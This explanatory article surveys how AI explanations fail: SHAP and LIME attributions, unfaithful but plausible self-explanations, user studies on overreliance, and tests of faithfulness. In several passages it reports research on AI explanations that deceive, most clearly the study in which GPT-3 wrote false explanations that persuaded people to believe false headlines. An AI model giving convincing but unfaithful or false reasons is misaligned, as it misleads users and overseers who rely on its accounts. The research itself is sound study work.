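# When AI Explanations Fail: Detecting It, Warning Users and Offering Other Support

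## What explanations are for and the ways they fail

Many AI systems give a reason along with their output. A credit model may list the facts that counted against an applicant, and a chatbot may write out the steps that led to its answer. In this field, an *explanation* is any information that a user receives as the reason for a system's output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research area that produces and tests explanations. It began with the expert systems of more than three decades ago and revived in the 2010s. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) attributes the revival partly to distrust and ethical worries that were holding back the use of AI.

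An AI explanation involves a *model*, an *explainer* and a *user*. The model makes the prediction or recommendation. The explainer is the method that produces the explanation, either a separate program that probes the finished model or the model itself. The user reads the explanation and has a decision to make. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation succeeds only if the model is accurate, the explainer reflects the model and meets the user's needs, and the user understands the explanation and uses it properly. If any of these conditions isn't met, the result is an *explanation failure*.

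In his survey of philosophy and psychology, Miller finds that people ask for explanations mostly to learn, and that they tend to ask when something has surprised them. They usually ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, or why it refused her when it accepted her neighbour, and the two questions can have different answers.

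Designers can also use explanations to persuade. Miller points out that if they want explanations to build trust, a less likely but more convincing reason may suit them better than the true cause. Their goal then differs from that of the user, who wants to understand the decision. Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it.

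### The main kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the best-known methods. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the features as the players and the difference between this prediction and the average one as the payoff.

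A made-up lender shows the arithmetic. Its model computes

score = 15 + income − debt + 2 × years in current job

with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and recommends a loan at 50 points or more. The average applicant scores 55. One applicant scores 48, so the model recommends refusal. For a linear model like this one, with features that vary independently, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

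| Feature | This applicant | Average | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | 30 | 40 | 1 | −10 |
| Debt (£1,000s) | 5 | 10 | −1 | +5 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

The values sum to −7, which is the distance from 55 down to 48. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves the same identity for models with several outputs. The −10 means that this applicant's income took ten points off the average score, not that she needs £10,000 more to get the loan.

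Most models are not linear, so a feature's contribution depends on which other features have already been included. SHAP adds features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. Suppose the lender gave ten bonus points only to applicants with both low debt and a long-held job, and a feature not yet added counted as an unmet condition. Whichever of the two is added second contributes all ten points, so each averages five. An officer who reads "+5 for low debt" cannot tell that low debt alone earns nothing. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each extra feature in the model (20 features give over a million), so SHAP tools often estimate the values from a sample.

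Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. LIME alters the input many times, collects the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A LIME score is a coefficient in that small model. Lundberg and Lee show that with LIME's usual settings, the scores need not add up to the prediction.

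A *heatmap* is feature attribution in colour, laid over the words of a text or the pixels of an image.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant in the table needs two more points, so £2,000 more income, £2,000 less debt or one more year in the job would each be enough. The paper suggests that several varied counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one alone.

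A *self-explanation* is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. It can take any of the forms above. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that rates a film review as negative. The model may point to the word "boring", or state that the rating would have been positive if the word had been "great" instead. It may also show step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought. Unlike SHAP or LIME, a self-explanation involves no separate measurement procedure, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

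### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that language-processing researchers kept confusing the two, which is easy to do because one explanation can have both. The SHAP table above is faithful because its points are the model's actual arithmetic, and plausible because a loan officer would expect income, debt and job history to matter.

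A plausible explanation is dangerous when it is unfaithful. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction really depends on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. The physician finds the listed reasons medically sensible and stops checking. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge believes it describes the model's reasoning.

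An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A model may give 120 as the value of 5! because it has memorised the answer. Saying so would be true but would not help a student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use. Their two examples support this, since the physician, unlike the student, would have been far better off with the true but odd-looking explanation about weekdays.

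Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that is neither plausible nor faithful: a heatmap that highlights random punctuation marks when the model is wrong and random content words when it is right. The highlights don't reflect what the model did, but users would make better decisions with them because they look sillier when the model is wrong. So better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

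Users also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a user who understood the model well enough to check the explanation against it would not need the explanation. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every simplification loses something, and want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

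Self-explanations are the most disputed case. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training pushes language models towards plausibility, because the models learn from human writing and then from human raters who reward answers that sound coherent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether self-explanations reflect real introspection. It adds that existing tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to them, partly because the same model can give different answers and different reasons from one run to the next. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations from every model it tested helped a second model predict the first one's behaviour. Self-explanations therefore seem to carry some information about how a model behaves, although even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the second model's wrong guesses.

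### Where failures arise

Bove and colleagues sort explanation failures by origin: some come from the system, others from the user's reading of it.

On the system's side, an explanation is *misleading* when the model is wrong or the explainer is unfaithful. Even a clearly reasoned explanation can mislead. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, describe a person who calculates 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 by adding first and shows each step, which may well convince a reader who has forgotten that multiplication comes first. Such cases may be uncommon on easy questions. Of the 137 explanations they examined from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, none seemed misleading to more than one of the three raters. But the raters saw only the text, so they could not have told whether a sensible reason had anything to do with how GPT-4 got its answer.

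*Contradictory* explanations give conflicting information even though the model is accurate and each explanation is faithful. Bove and colleagues distinguish these forms:

- *Competing* explanations conflict within themselves. A feature attribution might count a high salary in an applicant's favour and the high tax bill that comes with it against her. A set of counterfactuals can suggest steps that pull in opposite directions.
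- *Unstable* explanations change when they seemingly should not, between two near-identical applicants or even between two runs on the same one. Random sampling inside the explainer is a common cause. Sometimes, though, the model itself changes abruptly between similar cases, and a faithful explanation has to show that.
- *Incompatible* explanations come from different explainers, or from one explainer with different settings. SHAP and LIME rest on different assumptions, so they can rank the same features differently with neither in error. This leaves room for abuse, since a lender could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look best.

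The remaining failures occur on the user's side, when nothing is technically wrong. A *mismatch* means that the explanation has the wrong form for the user's question. For instance, doctors in a design workshop for a diagnosis tool wanted alternative hypotheses, but the tool gave them feature scores. A *counterintuitive* explanation contradicts what an expert knows, which may lead the expert to reject a correct prediction or to find a fault in the model. *Biased inferences* come from ordinary habits of thought. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust regardless of its quality, and others in which people found longer explanations more plausible. Bias can also lower trust, as when seeing the system's weaknesses early makes a user trust everything that follows less.

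The typology is useful for diagnosis, but every category after the misleading ones assumes that the model is accurate and the explainer faithful, and users cannot assume this. An officer who sees a strange explanation does not know whether it is true but counterintuitive, or unfaithful. Bove and colleagues therefore want developers to test faithfulness first, which they can do without involving users. They exempt explainers that follow a fixed formula, which they treat as faithful by design. This exemption seems too generous. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone tests it, and the warning also applies to a formula.

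### A loan officer and 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a model, each with an explanation. The model gets 850 recommendations right and 150 wrong. Two hundred of the explanations are low-quality, and 60 of those accompany wrong recommendations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) defines a low-quality explanation as one that does not reflect the model's reasoning accurately and consistently, or does not make sense to the user.

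| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality explanation | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Adequate explanation | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Under Bove and colleagues' definition, the 150 wrong recommendations and the 140 right ones with poor explanations are all failures, so 290 of these cases have failed before the officer reads anything.

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs the user accepts. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs the user rejects. If the officer accepts 45 of the 150 wrong recommendations and rejects 85 of the 850 right ones, her overreliance rate is 30% and her underreliance rate is 10%. She then decides 870 cases correctly, 20 more than if she had accepted every recommendation. Neither rate means much alone, because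 an officer who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance rate of zero but get 850 cases wrong.

A *fallback* is what the system does instead of showing an explanation as usual. It has four parts. A trigger determines when the fallback applies, for example when an explanation scores badly on a faithfulness test. A warning alerts the officer that something is wrong. Alternative support gives her something else to work with, such as the applicant's documents or a second reviewer. An update rule sets out how the lender changes the other parts once results come in.

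An older kind of system holds back a prediction when the model's probabilities are nearly even or when a case looks unlike the training data. Neither condition has much to do with the explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues point to models that have learned a shortcut and give accurate, confident predictions based on the wrong features. A loan model might do well for a year by favouring applicants from one branch because that branch happened to have safer customers. In Stradiotti and colleagues' study of soccer-shot predictions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that people rated poor.

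The remedies also differ. When a recommendation is uncertain, the officer should decide the case afresh. When only the explanation is bad, the recommendation may still be useful, and 140 of the 200 in the table are right. A lender that withholds the whole output in those 200 cases loses the 140 correct recommendations. If it hides only the explanation, the officer still sees the 60 wrong ones, but without any stated reasons to check. A trigger based only on explanation quality will also miss the 90 wrong recommendations whose explanations are adequate.

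## How a failed explanation leads to a worse decision

A failed explanation does harm only when somebody acts on it. The loan officer could still have made the right decision in all 290 cases where the explanation failed, by rejecting the wrong recommendations and accepting the right ones. Experiments with real users show how far people fall short of this. Many experiments compare people who see only the system's answer with people who also see an explanation, and count how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

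Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Users may assume a system is competent because it gives reasons, or they may interpret a flawed explanation to fit an answer they have already accepted. Fluent reasons can make them feel they understand more than they do. Checking also takes effort, which many users don't make. Few experiments isolate one mechanism from the others, so deciding which one explains a given result is often a matter of judgement.

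### Reasons as a sign of competence

People give weight to a reason simply because it is offered. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a trivial one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) cited this result to explain why they expected false AI explanations to persuade people, and tested the idea on news headlines.

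In one study, 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on each one, and could then revise their ratings. One group saw only the verdicts, and another also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

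Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write several false explanations for each headline and kept those that ranked highest for relevance and lack of repetition, so an ordinary mistaken explanation might persuade less. They also report that false explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned that comparison in advance. The difference may arise because an honest verdict often agrees with what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for change.

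GPT-3 is several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. Later experiments used newer models and ordinary advice that was not meant to deceive, and they also found that giving reasons makes people accept more advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people made judgments from short tables of facts. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether an adult earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A quarter got no explanation with it, and the rest read one in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Accuracy was about the same in every condition, but people followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

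The neutral explanations had the clearest effect on reliance, which tapered off when the language became extreme, although the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. Toning down the prose would therefore not remove the problem. An exploratory analysis found that explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not change. Of the people who saw only predictions, 30% were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with more recent models. They have not yet tested these on people, but found them similar enough that they don't expect very different reactions.

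In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car listings each and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, had judged every listing from its photos and specifications together, and the researchers chose listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. People became more accurate, but no better at catching the model's errors. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored about 75%, while the best of the four groups scored 66.9%, so almost anything that made people accept more advice was bound to raise their accuracy.

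Half of the participants also saw what the model concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers had balanced the listings so that the overall advice was equally likely to be right whether or not these two conclusions agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When the two conclusions agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Both conclusions came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The wrong-advice figures come from only eight listings, so their exact size is uncertain.

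A gain in accuracy can hide this. With the model right three times in four, accuracy on those listings rises by

0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8 percentage points.

If the model were right less than about 58% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy. A lender who looked only at the 3.8 points might conclude that officers were using the extra information to check the model, even though they had become worse at catching its errors.

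### Fitting the explanation to the answer

Once a reader has accepted an answer, even a strange explanation may not change their mind. The clearest case comes from hospital medicine, where regulators had hoped explanations would let clinicians catch faulty models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

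Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
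|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0% without AI.*

Heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help a little, but the trial did not establish that they do.

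The heatmaps faithfully highlighted the irrelevant features the model was using, such as low bone density, which gave it a clue to the patient's age. A clinician who understood this should have discounted the prediction. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is communicating. Someone who already thinks pneumonia is likely may see colour on a chest X-ray and assume that it marks a sign of pneumonia. The trial did not record how clinicians interpreted the colours, so this is a guess.

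The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and its models are now old. But in Mishra and colleagues' 2026 experiment, written explanations from a far more capable model did no better at helping people catch errors. That result may not apply to the trial's setting, since the experiment tested used-car buyers reading text rather than clinicians viewing heatmaps.

Knowledgeable people can also be misled when an explanation matches the AI's wrong answer. For *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) recruited 136 people, 83 of whom they classed as experts in bird identification. Participants named the species in a photo, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their answer. Some explanations were short texts, and others were the three most similar images from the model's training data. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it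 matched the species the AI predicted, even when that prediction was wrong.

Experts who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 57% of the time if the example photos did not match the AI's suggestion, but only 29% of the time if they did. Experts apparently took three consistent photos of the wrong bird as corroboration. Mismatched photos could even show the correct answer. In one case the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three example photos showed Tennessee warblers. Text explanations did not produce this pattern.

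This result shows a problem with an obvious fallback, which is to hide any explanation that doesn't fit the system's output. In the bird experiment, this would have removed the clues that helped experts resist a wrong answer and kept the explanations that misled them.

### When the answer is right and the reason is wrong

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong explanations do harm when the AI's answer is right. The study asked 160 people to tell apart Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. After a short test, participants classified twelve buildings, with or without help from GPT-4o. They then classified six more alone and described each style in their own words. The AI's answer was always right. The incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the photo but attributed them to the wrong style, so a participant who looked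 for the feature would find it.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the advice was always right, every mistake people made with the AI's help was a case of underreliance. The underreliance rate was 7.5% with correct explanations and 14.0% with incorrect ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An incorrect explanation can evidently make people reject a correct answer as well as accept a wrong one.

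The evidence on what people retain is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports impaired ability to do the task after the AI's help ends, but the gap between 72.5% and 63.3% is not statistically significant (p = 0.085). People who had read incorrect explanations did about as well alone as people who had seen only answers. They also improved by 11 percentage points on their own first test, so GPT-4o's answers had still taught them to sort buildings by style. The effect is clearer in their written descriptions of why a building belongs to a style, which scored reliably lower than those of people who had seen only answers, although not reliably lower than those of people who had received no help.

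The equivalent for the loan officer would be a year of sound recommendations with the wrong reasons attached. She might approve the right people all year, then train a new colleague on the wrong criteria, or have to explain a refusal herself when the system is offline.

### The feeling of understanding

The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand complicated things better than they do. A superficial explanation can strengthen this illusion. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's reasons, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable.

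An experiment that separates feeling from understanding needs an objective measure of understanding and explanations of known quality. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created both. They invented a task in which 200 participants predicted whether an AI would put each of a series of wavy lines in Class A or Class B. Researchers call this *forward simulation*, and it measures understanding because people who understand how a system decides should be able to predict its decisions.

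Each line combined random ups and downs with one meaningful feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, which took up 15% of the line. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the feature was hard to find without help. A heatmap highlighted the feature but didn't show which class it indicated, so participants had to work out the rule from the highlighted stretch. They practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's decision after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

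The researchers simulated an AI that always followed the rule, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like and could degrade it by a set amount by shifting the highlight sideways. At 70% correctness, 70% of the highlighted area covered the real feature and 30% covered a meaningless stretch next to it. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness.

| Correctness of the heatmap | AI decisions predicted correctly | Participants who could name the rule |
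|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Understanding was clearly lower when heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. At 70% correctness, understanding was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall further. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55% correctness, having set ten points in advance as the smallest loss that would matter.

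The comparison of 85% with 100% correctness was inconclusive. The observed loss was 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The data are therefore consistent with either a serious loss or no benefit from the last 15% of correctness.

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others stayed close to guessing. With heatmaps at 70% and 55% correctness, nobody predicted more than 75%. Poorer heatmaps therefore lowered the averages by preventing a minority from working out the rule, rather than by making everyone slightly worse. Even among the 23 successful participants, 11 named the wrong rule or none when the researchers asked what the AI was looking at.

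People's sense of their own understanding declined much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although hardly any of them could predict the AI or name its rule. Baer and colleagues then tested whether people who rated the explanations highly also predicted the AI well. With fully correct heatmaps, there was a weak to moderate link (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). At 85% correctness, the link had mostly disappeared. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small. If this result holds up, asking users whether an explanation helped them gives useful information only when the explanation was fully correct.

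### What this implies for a quality bar

A developer who wants to withhold bad explanations needs a cut-off score. Baer and colleagues detected no reliable loss of usefulness at 85%, but their interval is also consistent with a large loss, so the result doesn't justify setting the cut-off there. It is safer to conclude that usefulness had largely disappeared by 70% and that nobody knows where between 70% and 100% the loss occurs.

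In this task, raising the explanations' correctness from 55% to 70% would have been wasted work, because people were still close to guessing at both levels. When an explainer performs that badly, users lose very little understanding if the developer hides its output.

The minimum level of correctness should also apply to each explanation, not just to the average. Suppose an explainer averages 85% because half of its explanations are fully correct and the other half are 70% correct. Baer and colleagues' figures imply that users would learn something from the first half and almost nothing from the second, even though the average seems acceptable. Their participants never saw such a mixture, and it could be worse than the figures suggest, since people who see good explanations might come to trust the bad ones.

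These percentages don't carry over directly to a real system. Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a region they had planted. A developer with a real model usually has no planted region, and instead removes the features the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The two tests can give different results for the same explanation, so 85% overlap doesn't correspond to a score of 0.85 on a removal test. A developer has to find the cut-off by testing the system with its users.

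Every participant in the experiment saw a heatmap, so the results don't show whether a displaced highlight was worse than no highlight or merely useless. Hiding it might therefore prevent mistakes, if it drew attention away from the real feature, or only save users some time. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the results show whether people understood the system, but not how many wrong outputs they would accept at each level of explanation correctness.

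Meeting that standard would still not be enough. Even with perfect heatmaps, 28 of 51 participants correctly predicted fewer than 80% of the AI's decisions. When the researchers asked about the AI's rule, six participants described only the highlighted areas and did not mention the line underneath. They may never have understood what the heatmap was for.

### The cost of checking

The experiments so far suggest that explanations are useless or worse as a guard against error, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that they can reduce overreliance. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits. As Spitzer and colleagues summarise that work in their architecture paper, the explanation has to make the advice easier to verify. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer with a long justification may have reasonably judged that checking would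 take more effort than it was worth.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends more on how hard it is to verify the answer using the explanation than on how hard the task is. A large maze is hard to solve, yet anyone can check a route drawn through it. A loan decision may be easier to make but harder to check. Reading "low debt" takes a second, while finding out whether the applicant has undeclared debts could take an afternoon.

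This helps explain several of the results above. GPT-5.1's explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but gave used-car buyers no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is one reason the explanations didn't help people find errors. They cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful when they let a person check whether the answer is right. The bird photos did allow this for anyone who could recognise the species at a glance.

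Danry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared logical and illogical false explanations. The logical ones supported the verdict if you accepted their premises, while the illogical ones did not support it even then. A reader can notice that second fault without looking anything up. When the headline was false, belief in it was 0.35 points lower after an illogical explanation than after a logical one. They found no reliable difference for true headlines. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better protected, so a general habit of careful thinking may not replace having something specific to check.

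There is little direct evidence about effort. In the architecture experiment, people with incorrect explanations reported a higher workload (33.6%) than people with correct ones (28.3%) or with answers only (28.8%). They may have been struggling to reconcile the explanation with the building they saw. Marusich and colleagues found that people took longest to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations but were no more accurate, so extra time is poor evidence of checking.

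Making a check easy does not always improve decisions. In the used-car experiment, half of the participants could see at a glance when the photo assessment contradicted the specification assessment, but participants accepted wrong advice about 53% of the time whether or not they could see the conflict. The interface did not tell them what a conflict meant or what to do about it. In Marusich and colleagues' study, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which should have taught them to be wary, but the explanations still seem to have made them less discerning.

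The clinicians are the hardest case to explain, because they had medical training and a faithful heatmap that put the irrelevant feature in plain view. Perhaps the feature was hard to recognise, since a patch of colour over bone does not show that the model is estimating the patient's age. A line of text under the X-ray naming bone density would have made the check much easier. Jabbour and colleagues tested only heatmaps, so it is unknown whether clinicians would then have rejected the prediction.

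## Checking a feature attribution before it is shown

Users usually can't tell from reading an attribution whether it is faithful. The developer can test it by running the model again on altered inputs and comparing the results with the attribution. These checks need no human ratings, and a system can run most of them before it displays anything. But they require extra runs of the model, and each misses some kinds of failure.

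### Screening the method

Some explainers are so insensitive to the model that it isn't worth checking their output case by case. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for methods that produce heatmaps over images. In the weight test, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the label test, they trained a new copy of the model on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

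Heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random values. Plain gradients measure how much the score moves when each pixel changes slightly, while GradCAM works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, produced nearly the same heatmap as before. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. Such problems were hard to notice by looking at the heatmaps. With Integrated Gradients, another method, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

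The weight test needs no training, and the label test needs one full retraining. A developer needs to run them only once per method and model. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on the model, not that the heatmap is correct. Failing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed and highlighted the correct object. A developer should therefore run the tests on her own kind of data instead of relying on a published list of good and bad methods.

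### The deletion test

The most common check on a single attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how far the model's score falls. In a table of facts, "removing" a feature usually means replacing its value with a stand-in, such as the average. Researchers call the fall *comprehensiveness*:

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score without the top features

Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a 0.82 probability of default and recommends refusal. The explanation lists three features as the main reasons. When the system removes them, the probability falls by 0.03, to 0.79. The system also removes three randomly chosen features, repeats this many times, and finds that the probability falls by an average of 0.12, to 0.70. Removing the listed features has only a quarter of the effect of removing random ones, so the system should flag the attribution.

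The average drop in score across random draws can differ from the drop in a typical draw. Suppose the model has twelve features, one worth 0.37 and the other eleven worth 0.01 each. Removing three random features lowers the score by 3 × 0.48 ÷ 12 = 0.12 on average, but three draws in four miss the important feature and lower it by only 0.03. Removing the three features named by an explanation that missed the important one would also lower the score by 0.03, so the failure would show up in a comparison with the average but not with the median.

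The flag can also be false, for several reasons:

- *Backups.* If the model penalises anyone with either a missed payment or a default, and this applicant has both, removing the missed payment changes nothing because the default still triggers the penalty. The missed payment was still a genuine reason.
- *Cancelling effects.* The top three features may have the largest effects but push in different directions. Contributions of +0.15, −0.17 and +0.05 add up to 0.03. If every other feature contributes +0.04, removing three of those lowers the score by 0.12, even though the ranking is correct.
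- *Impossible inputs.* Random replacement can create a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model never learned from such people, so the fall to 0.70 may say little about how it treats real applicants.
- *Different stand-ins.* The explainer may have compared the applicant with the average customer, while the test replaces her values with those of a typical approved one. A feature that is far from the first reference can be close to the second.

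*CID* (2025), which proposes another way of ranking features, likewise attributes irregular deletion results to interactions, correlations and non-linear models.

A second measurement, *sufficiency*, can help when other features act as backups. It is the fall in score when the model keeps only the listed features. If the three features alone keep the score near 0.82, they are probably real reasons that other features duplicate. If the score falls sharply, the flag is more credible. If effects may be cancelling out, the developer can remove only the features that pushed towards refusal.

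With 100 random draws, the deletion test takes 102 runs of the model, which requires little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large neural network. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a test that needs only three runs. It alters the top-ranked feature and then the bottom-ranked one by the same amount, and counts a violation if changing the top one moves the prediction less. This test does not check the features in between. The paper also tests whether features with scores near zero have no effect, which can reveal an important feature that the explanation left out.

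### When faithfulness tests disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with a toy model that has four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions on both measures and on a third, *infidelity*, which is the average squared difference between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the actual change.

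| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one of the three tests. The one in the top row exactly matches the effect of every single feature but scores worst on the other two tests. This happens because pairs of features in this model behave differently from single ones, and not because of measurement error.

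Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what users should learn from the explanation. It might mean that the prediction depends on the identified features, that those features are enough to produce the prediction, or that users can predict from the attribution scores what happens when a feature changes.

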